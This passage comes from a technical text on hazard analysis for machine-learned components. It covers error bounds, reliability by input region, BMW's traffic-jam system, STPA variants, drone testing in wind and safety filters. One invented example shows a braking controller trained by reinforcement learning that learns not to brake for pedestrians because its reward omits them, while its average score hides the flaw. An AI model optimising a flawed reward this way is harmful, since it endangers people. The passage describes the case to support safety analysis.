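The reply therefore holds only for large differences in RPN. Small differences mean even less with a learned component, because moving from summer to winter can change the occurrence rating. A team can reasonably use the RPN for a first sort if it also reviews every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. It should not treat an RPN below some cut-off as evidence that a detector is safe.

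### Bounds on the error

Engineers who want an actual probability have several alternatives to ranks. Kaindl and Kramer propose generalisation error bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A typical bound has this form:

true error ≤ error on the training data + f(H, D, δ)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. H is the set of models that the training method could have produced, and D is the training data. The extra term f accounts for the chance that a flexible model has fitted its examples by luck. Engineers would enter the bound in the hazard analysis in place of the measured error. If the resulting hazard rate exceeded the tolerable rate, they would collect more data and train again.

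When Kaindl and Kramer wrote in 2020, error bounds for deep networks still differed from the measured errors by orders of magnitude. Models with lower bounds tended to have lower errors, so the bounds could help in choosing between models, but they could not show that a braking system was safe.

A tighter bound would still depend on the data in use resembling the training data. Suppose a bound guarantees an error of at most 2 per cent for the detector when 5 per cent of pedestrians appear at night. The detector's true error is 1.45 per cent, so the bound is correct. When the night share rises to 20 per cent, the error rises to 2.8 per cent and the guarantee no longer applies. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that engineers can break the assumption themselves by adding rare cases to the training data, which a safety team would want to do.

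### Reliability by region

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, deal with changing conditions directly. They apply the weighted sum at a much finer scale, dividing all possible inputs into small cells:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell. The Opᵢ values form the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system.

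Analysts first divide the inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate from operational data how often inputs fall in each cell, then sample inputs within each cell to see how often the model gets them wrong. Finally, they add up the results and calculate an upper confidence limit.

Dong and colleagues demonstrated this on a practice problem from the railway company Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points on a square. Using 62,500 cells, they estimated the error at 0.49 per cent. Counting every cell equally gave 0.30 per cent, which was too low because the model made more of its errors where inputs were common.

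The result also calls for caution, because the upper confidence limit was 0.49 per cent as well, far below the model's 1.8 per cent error on ordinary test data. One possible reason is that the method takes the model's own majority answer as the correct label in cells that contain no data. An empty cell where the model is consistently wrong therefore counts as almost free of errors. The confidence limit does not include the uncertainty in that assumption.

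Pictures are harder to handle than points on a square because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Dong and colleagues compress the pictures into a few features and examine only a sample of cells. They also need data that match actual use, but engineers usually balance training sets so that a model learns every class well. Dividing the braking car's conditions into day, night and rain would be much cruder, but the company could count pedestrians in each condition and update the shares when they changed.

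### BMW's traffic-jam system

Werling and colleagues describe the framework that BMW used to develop its first Level 3 system and gain approval for it. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over on request. BMW's system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For short-lived situations, the framework calculates risk as a product of real rates and probabilities:

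injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

In one example with illustrative figures, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes and blocks part of the car's path. This happens once every 50 hours of driving. If the car does not react, it always hits the vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the makers allow one death per billion hours from this situation, the system can fail to react in at most one encounter in 2 million. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving.

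BMW's engineers use redundancy to reduce testing. In a simplified design, camera, lidar and radar each have their own detector, and the car brakes if at least two of them request it. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. This gives about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. If the sensors fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing the whole system would take roughly 100,000 encounters to support the same figure.

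That saving depends on assuming independence, and the dark-clothing example shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. The framework therefore includes a search for shared conditions. On a test track, engineers vary factors such as speed, rain and the obstacle's angle, and measure how each affects the distance at which a sensor detects the obstacle. They link these factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a probability distribution for each. A computer then draws thousands of random situations from the network and calculates the outcome of each.

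For the half-blocked lane, the simulation gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, compared with an illustrative rate of 0.15 for human drivers across all situations. The simulated risk depended heavily on the car's speed and hardly at all on the accuracy of its brake control. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it unavailable too often. The engineers noticed that vehicles pushed into the lane when the next lane was congested, so they limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic beside it, a remedy they would not have found from three ranks and their product.

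The calculation covers only situations and factors that someone has identified, and Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that guarantees a complete list. BMW therefore continues to monitor the cars in use. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing within expectations but give no injury rates, so outsiders cannot compare the predictions with the results.

### Hazards without probabilities

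STPA assigns no probabilities, so it avoids these calculations. An analyst cannot use a low occurrence rating to remove a failure to brake for a pedestrian (UCA-1) from the list. This is an advantage when the rating may be based on a validation set from another country.

The constraint derived from UCA-1 requires the car to brake for every pedestrian in its path, but no detector can guarantee that. Werling and colleagues similarly say that testing will always turn up violations of a requirement to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre. The makers still have to decide how many violations they will tolerate and whether to work on night pictures or needless braking next month. STPA doesn't provide numbers for either decision, but the makers can use its loss scenarios to identify which numbers they need. If one scenario involves a person in dark clothing at dusk, they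 can measure the miss rate for such people and estimate how often the car will meet them, instead of relying on an average for the whole night.

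## STPA control structures that include data and training

The control structure for the braking car has two controllers, the driver and the braking controller, and includes the detector only as a source of reports. It does little to help an analyst explain why a report was wrong, because it leaves out the people who chose the pictures, the labels and the confidence threshold.

STPA lets analysts add them, since a controller can be a person or an organisation as well as a machine. Leveson and Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook*, count managers who set priorities and airlines that issue operating procedures as exercising control. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper on safety engineering for products with learned components, also mentions staff training, human oversight and government regulation. For the braking car, the added part of the diagram might look like this:

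| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Data team | Set requirements for the pictures | Report on what the data set contains |
| Data team | Camera crews and labellers | Request pictures; issue labelling instructions | Number of pictures; samples of labels |
| Training team | Detector | Choose the data set, network and threshold; release the detector | Test results; reports from cars in use |

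The picture request from the pipeline worksheet now becomes an unsafe control action:

- UCA-5: The data team provides a picture request with no minimum for night when people will drive the car after dark (H-1).

The worksheet already recorded this defect and its cause. With the control structure, the analyst also examines what the data team knew. The team's process model was that the collection covered the conditions of use, and its main feedback was the total number of pictures, which rose on schedule. A weekly count of pedestrians by time of day would have corrected the process model before training began.

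### Data and objectives as control actions

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, applied STPA in this way to two systems in the United States. One produces risk scores that doctors and pharmacists use to judge whether a patient may misuse prescription drugs. The other performs facial recognition for the police. The team had no direct access to the working systems or their data, so it relied mainly on manuals, patents, testimony and earlier research.

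The diagram for facial recognition has an operating side and a development side, which both control the algorithm at the bottom. The development team is the controller on the development side, and its decisions are the control actions. The team controls three processes: framing the problem and choosing data; modelling; and deployment, with later observation and audit.

For the drug scores, Jatho and colleagues examined five early decisions: defining the problem, defining the objective function (the quantity that training tries to improve), selecting the data set, selecting the input variables, and normalising the data (putting them on a common scale). The choice of objective function, for example, can be unsafe because the scores are meant to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but their target is drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. A patient in pain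 who is refused treatment because of a high score may buy drugs on the street, which puts the patient in more danger even though diversion falls.

Nationally, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the monitoring programmes, while overdose deaths rose. This pattern does not establish that the scores caused deaths. Other researchers had already identified the mismatch, so the case is better evidence that STPA can readily represent such a problem than that analysts using it would have found an unknown one.

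In the facial recognition case, the development team fails to define success metrics that cover social and ethical effects, such as the harm of accusing an innocent person. It therefore evaluates the system on accuracy alone, and investigators receive matches without enough information about their weaknesses. An investigator trusts a match with someone who merely resembles the suspect, a witness wrongly confirms it, and a court issues a warrant. High accuracy would not prevent this. Jatho and colleagues calculate that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would misidentify 5,400 people if the police used it on all 5.4 million adults in New York City.

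The four types of unsafe control action fit these decisions unevenly. The table for the drug scores marks "not provided" and "too early or too late" as not applicable to all five decisions. A team can hardly train a model without an objective or data, so almost every problem falls under "provided". The entries under "provided" are also very broad. The table links choosing the data set to every hazard except a leaked score, without giving any context to show which choice would be unsafe. Under the handbook's rules, a team would still have to complete these entries before they counted as unsafe control actions.

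### DeepSTPA

DeepSTPA, a 2023 method published with a survey of 31 papers, offers finer categories. It also extends the control structure by treating stages of the model's life cycle and layers inside the network as separate control loops.

Its subcategories of unsafe control action include "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which HILLS also uses as guide words. For the labels on the braking car's pictures, they might produce these entries:

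| Subcategory | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A labeller marks a pedestrian as a litter bin |
| Invalid | A box has a negative width, so the training program rejects it |
| Incomplete | Labellers leave out people standing in front of dark hedges |
| Perturbed | An attacker moves some of the boxes |

These words are compatible with the handbook's claim that its four types are complete, because they all describe something that a controller provides. Leveson and Thomas already divide "provided" into actions that are never safe in a given context, actions that are too weak or too strong, and actions in the wrong direction. Those divisions suit a brake command, which has a strength, but are less helpful for a set of labels, which a team needs to check separately for mistakes, gaps and tampering.

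In DeepSTPA's worked case, analysts trace a missing brake signal in an emergency braking system back to an incomplete reward function. In an invented example, suppose engineers train a braking controller by reinforcement learning. The reward function subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle and 1 point each time the car brakes, to discourage needless braking, but has no term for pedestrians, so the controller could learn not to brake for them.

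In training, the controller loses 1 point for braking, whether a lorry or a pedestrian is ahead. It loses 100 points for driving on if a lorry is ahead but none if a pedestrian is, so training favours braking for lorries and driving on for pedestrians. The trained controller then gives no brake signal when someone steps into the road, which is UCA-1.

The training loop also shows why nobody noticed the problem. In this loop, the developer is the controller, the reward function is the control action, and the feedback is the average score in simulated drives. A learned controller that ignores pedestrians loses fewer points than one that brakes for them, so the feedback supports the developer's mistaken belief that the learned controller is safe. Adding the missing penalty would remove this cause. Counting simulated collisions separately from the reward would also reveal other missing penalties,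 if the simulation includes the relevant road users.

### PHASE and its three cases

The Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE) concentrates on the people and processes around a model. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, wrote it as a guideline for analysts with no training in system safety, after applying ordinary STPA to three systems. The first, from a Dutch project, uses linear regression to warn physicians of late-onset sepsis in premature babies. The second, from a Canadian project, uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a human in the loop. The third generates images from text, and artists use it to sketch scenes for videos.

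They sorted the losses into three kinds:

| Case | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Death or injury of a baby | Lost time; damage to the physician's credibility | Loss of privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Death or injury of the patient | Lost efficiency; lost money | Loss of comfort and autonomy |
| Image generation | None listed | Lost efficiency, quality or reputation | Loss of creativity, diversity or accessibility |

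Each of the three cases has three system boundaries, and each boundary has its own control diagram, for a total of nine diagrams. In the sepsis and image generation cases, the boundaries cover data preparation, model development, and model use. In the insulin case, they cover development, automatic dosing, and the patient's use of the device.

The choice of system boundary changes what counts as a hazard. For a team analysing the running car, a data set without night pictures is a cause, which STPA does not count as a hazard. For a team analysing data preparation, the system is the process that produces the data set, so the same data set is a hazardous state of that system. Both treatments are sound, but someone has to connect them, or the data team's hazards may not be linked to accidents such as hitting a pedestrian.

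The direction of control can also depend on how people use a model. The sepsis warning is feedback if physicians are free to ignore it, but it becomes a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, because it then constrains their decisions. Hospitals with different policies therefore need different diagrams for the same software.

Rismani and colleagues found three types of unsafe control action:

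- **Functional:** a controller malfunctions, as when the insulin pump cannot release enough insulin.
- **Poor design or misuse:** someone makes a bad choice, such as a filter threshold that lets harmful prompts through.
- **Communication or coordination:** people fail to pass something on, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements.

These types classify actions by their origin, while the handbook's four classify them by what the controller does, so analysts can use both. The functional type needs care, though. If a pump receives a correct, safe command but releases too little insulin, ordinary STPA treats the failure as a loss scenario in its last step, unless analysts model the pump as a controller, as one PHASE diagram does.

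One unsafe control action in the sepsis case is selecting input variables that already reflect a physician's suspicion of sepsis. A model built with such variables could easily pass a test. Suppose one variable records whether staff have ordered a blood test for infection. In old records, such an order precedes most diagnoses, so a model that uses it scores very well. But the warning is supposed to come before anyone suspects sepsis, when nobody has ordered the test. The model then gives the baby a low risk, the physician waits, and treatment starts late.

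### A missing feedback loop

A recurring loss scenario in the PHASE cases starts when model developers and data collectors work separately. The developers often train on a data set that another group collected and processed earlier, and they have no channel for telling that group what went wrong.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of image generation, gives enough detail to follow such a scenario from start to finish. The researchers interviewed eight people who build, evaluate or manage image generation systems and held workshops with 15 artists, then analysed how a company might prepare pictures and captions for training. They found that a filter that removes non-English captions may also remove English words that are new or used only by certain social groups.

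Suppose the data team sets up this filter, finds that plenty of picture-caption pairs remain, and closes the project. Six months later, other developers train a model on the filtered data. Their test prompts come from the same filtered captions, so the new words are missing from the test as well. After release, an artist types a word from her community's slang and gets an unrelated picture. She complains to the product team, which assumes the model is too small and orders a larger one. The developers train it on the same data, and it fails on the same word.

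In STPA terms, the scenario looks like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Losses | Diversity; accessibility |
| Hazard | The process creates a data set that lacks diversity |
| Unsafe control action | The data team provides a language filter that removes new English words when the intended users include people who use them |
| Process model | The filter removes only other languages |
| Feedback received | Number of pairs remaining |
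| Feedback missing | Samples of removed captions; prompts that fail after training |
| Constraint | The data team must keep captions that contain words in use among the intended users |

Using a larger model would not fix any of these entries. With a sample of the removed captions, the data team could discover the mistake before training, and with a list of failed prompts, it could correct the filter afterwards. In the PHASE analysis of data preparation, Rismani and colleagues identify a similar gap between data scientists and the responsible-AI analyst who sets their safety requirements. They suggest that the company may need a formal approval step for data quality.

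Timing also matters when the diagram contains more than one team. The 2023 study lists 22 unsafe control actions for data preparation. In one, the responsible-AI team gives the product team its filtering requirements too late for anyone to build the filters. Rismani and colleagues link this delay to all three of their hazards: poor-quality pairs, harmful content and lack of diversity. Jatho and colleagues ruled out timing for the five decisions in the drug-score case, perhaps because they treated the developers as a single controller.

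A control diagram has arrows for instructions and reports, but it captures joint decisions and informal influence between teams less well. PHASE inherits this limitation from STPA, as its developers acknowledge.

### Whether a network layer is a controller

DeepSTPA and PHASE differ most in how they treat the inside of the network. DeepSTPA gives individual layers their own control loops. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers choose the data and the architecture, but do not control what the model learns and sometimes do not understand it. In their view, this makes it less useful to draw a boundary around the model itself. The 2023 image study left out the architecture because it was hard to divide into components or to model as a control structure.

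The handbook gives some support to each side. It recommends a boundary around the parts that designers have some control over, and designers do have some control over a network's layers. But it defines control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, usually while supervising the result, so influence alone does not count as control.

An engineer who sets the kernel size in an image network is performing a control action. The kernel size is the width of the small window of pixels that a layer combines at each position. The engineer sets it to 3, for example, for a purpose and can change it after a poor test. The layer's output should not be called a control action, because the layer only multiplies and adds the numbers it receives. It has no goal and does not supervise the next layer.

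Even the engineer's choice of kernel size is hard to write as a useful unsafe control action, because its effect depends on the rest of the network. If a network moves its window one pixel at a time, each layer with a kernel size of 3 widens the area that affects an output by 2 pixels, so after 20 such layers the area is 41 pixels wide. Ten layers with a kernel size of 5 reach the same width. To decide whether a kernel size of 3 is too small for a pedestrian 40 pixels tall, an analyst therefore needs to know the number of layers and how they connect.

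Examining a network's layers before training can reveal some design faults. Suppose a network halves the width of the image four times, and a distant pedestrian is 12 pixels wide in the original. After the fourth halving, the pedestrian is 0.75 of a cell wide, which may leave too little detail for the network to detect them. An engineer can work this out on paper and keep a more detailed version of the image for small objects.

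Layer loops can help analysts find limits that engineers built into a network, but not behaviour that the network learned from data. The detector that relied on painted stripes could have the same layers and kernel sizes as one trained on people crossing everywhere. Only the weights would differ, so analysts could not tell the two apart from their layer settings. They still need to examine the data and test the trained model.

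Analysts can still include the network by treating it like a human controller and examining its training and feedback without diagramming its insides. Senczyszyn and colleagues do something similar for a drone, dividing its mission into phases but treating the network as a single unit.

A mistake in drawing these loops may also matter less than the argument implies. Leveson and Thomas observe that confusing control with feedback usually has little effect on the results, because the search for loss scenarios also covers feedback. Lost time is the bigger problem, since a team that fills in rows for 50 network layers has less time to ask who chose the training images.

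### Over a hundred mitigations

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023), a presentation from the Aerospace Corporation, illustrates what such an analysis produces. The system it covers searches weekly reports by the corporation's managers for problems that could affect several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at launch sites. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone. Another compares them and passes them to a person if reports about different customers are at least 65 per cent similar.

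The analysis identified 13 control structures. Two of them show how far it extends beyond the models:

| Control structure | Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Corporate chief engineer's office | Train managers to report bad news | Number and source of negative items |
| Model tuning | Model developer | Set criteria for tuning | Training results, including the rate of false alarms |

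The reporting loop covers a failure that better models could not fix. If managers leave bad news out of their reports, the software cannot find it. In the tuning loop, a developer can meet a limit on false alarms with a model that flags nothing, so Crombie and Byrne set a separate requirement for the share of real problems that the system must detect.

The analysis produced more than 100 mitigations. Many are ordinary good management practices, such as clear procedures, peer reviews, access controls and a maintenance plan. Others are specific to AI, such as choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's input data. This mixture is reasonable for a system whose output depends on what managers write. But the presentation does not cover which measures the corporation adopted or whether the system then missed fewer problems.

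The number of loss scenarios is a poor guide to how thorough the analysis was. Crombie and Byrne count 69 that explain unsafe control actions, although the categories they list add up to 83. Of these, 39 come from applying the same three standard causes, such as a failure of the controller, to each of the 13 structures. Splitting one structure into two would add three more scenarios without revealing a new danger. Another 86 scenarios concern commands that are not carried out properly and problems in the controlled process.

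Software teams may be reluctant to put in the effort all this takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* cites research in which STPA seemed useful but too slow for rapid development, and developers often lacked the expertise. In the 2023 image study, the lead author needed 10 to 12 hours for each analysis of one stage, in addition to the interviews and workshops, and the results were only illustrative. PHASE may reduce the need for expertise, but only four graduate students tested its early draft. Keeping an analysis up to date takes further work. Crombie and Byrne found this easier with a modelling tool that stored the entries and generated the tables, and they used the tool for a later study of an image-processing system.

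## Testing a learned policy to find its loss scenarios

The braking controller follows a programmer's rule to brake if a collision is less than two seconds away. When an STPA team asks why the controller would withhold the Brake command (UCA-1), it can check each variable of the rule in the code. If the makers replace that software with a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, the team can still write the same unsafe control action, but it no longer has a rule to check.

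RL-STPA, a method by Senczyszyn and colleagues, replaces part of the team's reasoning with experiments. Engineers run the trained controller in a simulator, disturb it, and derive loss scenarios from the runs that go wrong. The similarly named *STPA-RL* (2024) instead trains a program to search for loss scenarios in a conventional system, the screen doors on a railway platform.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

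In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, which is usually a simulation. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number whose formula engineers have written. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and here it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected value of this sum:

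r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Senczyszyn and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a penalty for a crash 100 steps ahead has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

Engineers have to build everything they want from the policy, including safety, into the reward or the training conditions. Analysts using DeepSTPA, the method in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), also look for causes there, such as rewards too rare to guide training.

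### From mission phases to disturbed flights

The drone in the RL-STPA study delivers packages in a simulated forest. It is a model of the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter, and carries lidar, GPS and motion sensors. It may fly at up to 15 metres a second, but must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. The analysis starts like any other STPA, with losses and hazards. The first hazard is that the drone violates the minimum separation from an obstacle.

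The second step changes most. A conventional drone has separate software for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, so analysts can draw each as a separate controller. Here a single network does all three, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission by time instead, into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the policy on the whole mission but tested each phase separately. In the obstacle-avoidance test, the drone starts a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point on the other side. Each test can have its own score, which need not match the reward used in training. For obstacle avoidance, a drone that comes closer than the 0.25-metre limit gets a penalty of −5 × (0.25 − d) ÷ 0.25, where d is its distance in metres. At 0.15 metres, the penalty is −2.

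The team then applied the four standard types of unsafe control action to "obstacle avoidance". The agent may not avoid an obstacle, may swerve when there is none, may react too late, or may not turn hard enough. These categories are less precise here than for the Brake command because the network outputs only a stream of flight commands, with no separate command for obstacle avoidance. Analysts decide from the flight path whether those commands amounted to avoiding the tree, so "did not turn hard enough" means little more than that the drone hit something.

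To find causes, engineers disturb the system over a grid of values:

| What they disturb | Disturbances and ranges |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise (standard deviation 0 to 0.5); blocked field of view (0 to 50 per cent); delay (0 to 5 frames) |
| Actuators | Delayed response (0 to 5 time steps); random noise (standard deviation 0 to 0.5) |
| Surroundings | Wind (0 to 18 metres a second); fog (density 0 to 1); moving obstacles |

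Analysts compare the flight paths, look for similar failures, and check which conditions accompany them. The results lead to operating limits that keep the drone out of conditions it handles badly, and to changes in the reward or the curriculum (the sequence of training conditions) that aim to make it handle them better. After retraining, the analysts repeat the process.

### The drone in wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the policy for 20 million steps and reported obstacle-avoidance results from 20 runs in each condition. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the highest failure rate compatible with each result, using a one-sided 95 per cent bound.

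| Condition | Success | Failures in 20 runs | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 95% | 1 | 22% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 55% | 9 | 65% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 40% | 12 | 78% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 2 | 28% |

Strong wind clearly increased failures. If wind made no difference, the chance that all nine failures would fall in the 9 m/s runs rather than the calm ones would be about 1 in 1,600. The evidence for an effect from the cluster of trees is much weaker, because both failures in that comparison would fall in the cluster group by chance about one time in four. The study gives no results for three trees in wind, a likely combination in a forest.

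Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these runs that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres a second, provided that the obstacles resemble those in training, but the data do not support this. One of the 20 flights at that wind speed failed, so at 95 per cent confidence the true failure rate could be more than one in five. Even in calm air, where no flight failed, the true rate could be about one in seven. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of flights fail, engineers would need 299 runs without a failure.

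The study's definition of success is a bigger problem. In the calm runs with a single tree, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree, yet all of these runs counted as successes. Violating that distance is the first hazard on the study's own list, so by STPA's standard the drone was unsafe even without wind. However, an earlier set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), listed the minimum separation as maintained in the calm runs. A table of the closest approach in each run would have shown which account is correct.

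Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures in wind to commands that were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong, which they trace to too little wind in training. They planned 3 million further training steps at each wind level and a new penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The 2026 paper omits the results for lack of space, and the slides report only that adding wind to the curriculum raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent.

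That figure is the best evidence for the proposed cause. At the wind speed where the original policy failed in nearly half its flights, the retrained policy almost always succeeded. Some failures in strong wind might still be unavoidable, since 18 metres a second is faster than the drone is allowed to fly. The slides do not show whether the retrained drone kept its distance from the tree, or whether it still flew as well in calm air.

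### Finding failures with fewer runs

A grid becomes impractical once engineers combine disturbances. Seven of the disturbances in the table have a numerical range. Testing five values of each in every combination, with 20 runs per combination, would take about 1.6 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues name adaptive test selection as future work, and software testing researchers have developed several ways to do it.

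In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second network on the log of every step the agent took during training. This network learns to predict what the agent would do next, how the surroundings would change, and whether the attempt would end in failure. Given a new starting arrangement, it can estimate the outcome in about a millisecond, without running the simulator. A search program uses it to examine thousands of arrangements and picks 50 to run in the simulator.

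One of the test cases is a car that learned to park. The trained agent fails in 1.4 per cent of the recorded arrangements, and 50 random tests found 0.5 new failures on average. The guided search found 14.5 in the same number of tests. The best of the earlier methods, which predict the outcome directly from the arrangement, found 11.2, so most of the gain over random testing comes from guiding the search at all.

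A guided search can't replace the repeated runs of the drone study, because it chooses arrangements that are likely to fail. The parking agent failed in 29 per cent of the chosen tests, but that figure doesn't estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. Many failures may also share one cause. On a simulated road course, one version of the search produced about 37 failures per run, of which 33 were exact repeats of failures already in the training log. An analyst using STPA needs distinct explanations, so they still have to group the failures and work out what connects them.

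Other searches look for runs with a low reward instead. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that this works badly for a well-trained agent, whose reward is high almost everywhere. It concentrates tests on the parts of a task that people know are hard, which cut the testing effort by more than half compared with random tests. An STPA team already has such knowledge in the contexts of its unsafe control actions. For UCA-1, the first tests could place a pedestrian just inside the two-second limit.

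A policy's failures also change during training. Xu and colleagues reran 5,162 arrangements from the road course with the final version of the agent, and 518 had a different outcome. The agent now failed 291 that it had passed before, and passed the other 227. Chance explains some of these changes, since the same arrangement can turn out differently on two runs. Even so, the loss scenarios found for one version of a policy do not reliably predict those of the next.

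### A hazard boundary for any model

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by leaving the trained model out of the search. The search looks for combinations of a driving scenario and a component's output that would make the whole car unsafe, whichever network produces that output. Like the misperception patterns of Salay and colleagues, these combinations stay valid when engineers retrain the model. Salay and colleagues derived their patterns from physics and simulation of a chosen situation, while Sharifi and colleagues used a search program to choose both the situation and the errors.

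The test system is Pylot, open-source driving software, running in the CARLA simulator. The search replaces the output of Pylot's obstacle detector with invented objects, each with a class, a position, a size, and times when it appears and disappears. A run is unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. Seven numbers describe the scenario, including the weather and pedestrian density, and 11 describe each of up to two invented objects, for 29 in all.

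The same combination can be safe in one run and unsafe in the next, partly because CARLA moves pedestrians at random. Sharifi and colleagues therefore define the boundary by probability. They set a threshold of 10 per cent and look for points where about that share of the neighbouring combinations are unsafe. Each point gets a score:

score = largest gap between the threshold and the ends of the confidence interval ÷ 0.9

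A low score means the point is close to the boundary and there are enough runs to be sure of it. Suppose 2 of 20 neighbouring runs are unsafe. The share is exactly 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 30 per cent, so the score is 0.22. With 20 unsafe runs out of 200, the interval narrows to between 7 and 15 per cent and the score falls to about 0.05.

The search keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs. It pairs members of the two, simulates the pairs, and creates new members from those that came closest to the boundary. In 1,300 simulations, which took about two and a half days, the search found an average of 167 distinct points with a score below 0.10. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which treats each pair as a single unit, found 67, and random search found 0.5. Under a stricter limit of 0.03, however, the ordinary algorithm found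 12 points and the two-population search found none. No method reached 0.01, because the confidence intervals are too wide with only 1,300 runs.

Sharifi and colleagues intend the points for a monitor that switches the car to a fallback, such as stopping on the hard shoulder, when it nears the boundary. The points would stay valid if the detector were retrained, but not if the car got new brakes or planning software, because the simulations include the rest of the car. The encoding also leaves out some errors. Each invented object moves in a straight line across the picture between two times, so the search can't represent a detector that repeatedly loses and finds the same pedestrian, as a real one may.

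The points also don't explain why violations happen. Sharifi and colleagues accept that it is extremely difficult to work out why an output causes a violation in one scenario and not in another. Engineers using STPA need that explanation to decide what to change, whereas a monitor only has to detect when to intervene. The method would also be harder to apply to a policy like the drone's, because that policy outputs flight commands, and a whole sequence of commands is much harder to summarise in a few numbers than the path of a detected object.

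### A filter around the network

Engineers can also let the network propose commands and have ordinary software correct the dangerous ones. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to such a design for a hypothetical flight test. A neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. A safety filter between the network and the controls keeps the wingman away from the lead aircraft and inside the permitted airspace. A monitor tracks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

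The filter passes on a safe command unchanged. Otherwise it finds the command u that is closest to the network's command u_des and still satisfies every safety condition:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Here x is the state of the aircraft, and each BCᵢ is a condition that keeps it within a safe set. That set has to exclude states that meet the safety limits now but from which the aircraft can no longer avoid breaking them. For example, suppose the wingman must stay 100 metres from the lead aircraft and can reduce its closing speed by at most 5 metres per second each second (invented figures). If it is closing at 20 metres per second, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing, so the filter has to act by the time the gap is 140 metres.

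The filter changes where analysts spend their effort. Hobbs and colleagues give one cause for an unsafe command from the network, training that ignores the safety constraints, and nine for an unsafe command from the filter. The nine include a wrong position report, a mix-up between feet per second and knots, and an error by the person who enters the airspace boundary. They also found that someone could switch the filter off in flight and switch it back on when the aircraft was already too close to the other one. The interface therefore has to check the distance and warn the crew before the filter is switched back on.

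This division is sensible for the hazards the filter covers, because the filter blocks a dangerous command whatever caused the network to issue it. For other hazards, the single row about the network gives too little detail. The filter does not account for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, which can make the wingman lose control. Hobbs and colleagues leave that hazard to the safety pilot. Simulations with added disturbances, like those in RL-STPA, could show when the network tends to fly into jet wash, so that the pilot knows what to expect.

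One of their remedies for the network is to use the filter during training, but according to *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), agents trained with a filter always risk becoming dependent on it. Such an agent may never learn to keep its distance because the filter has always done so, which makes switching the filter off in flight more dangerous.

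A filter also depends on its inputs. In the braking car, the filter could overrule a network that accelerates towards a detected pedestrian, but it could not protect a pedestrian the detector misses.

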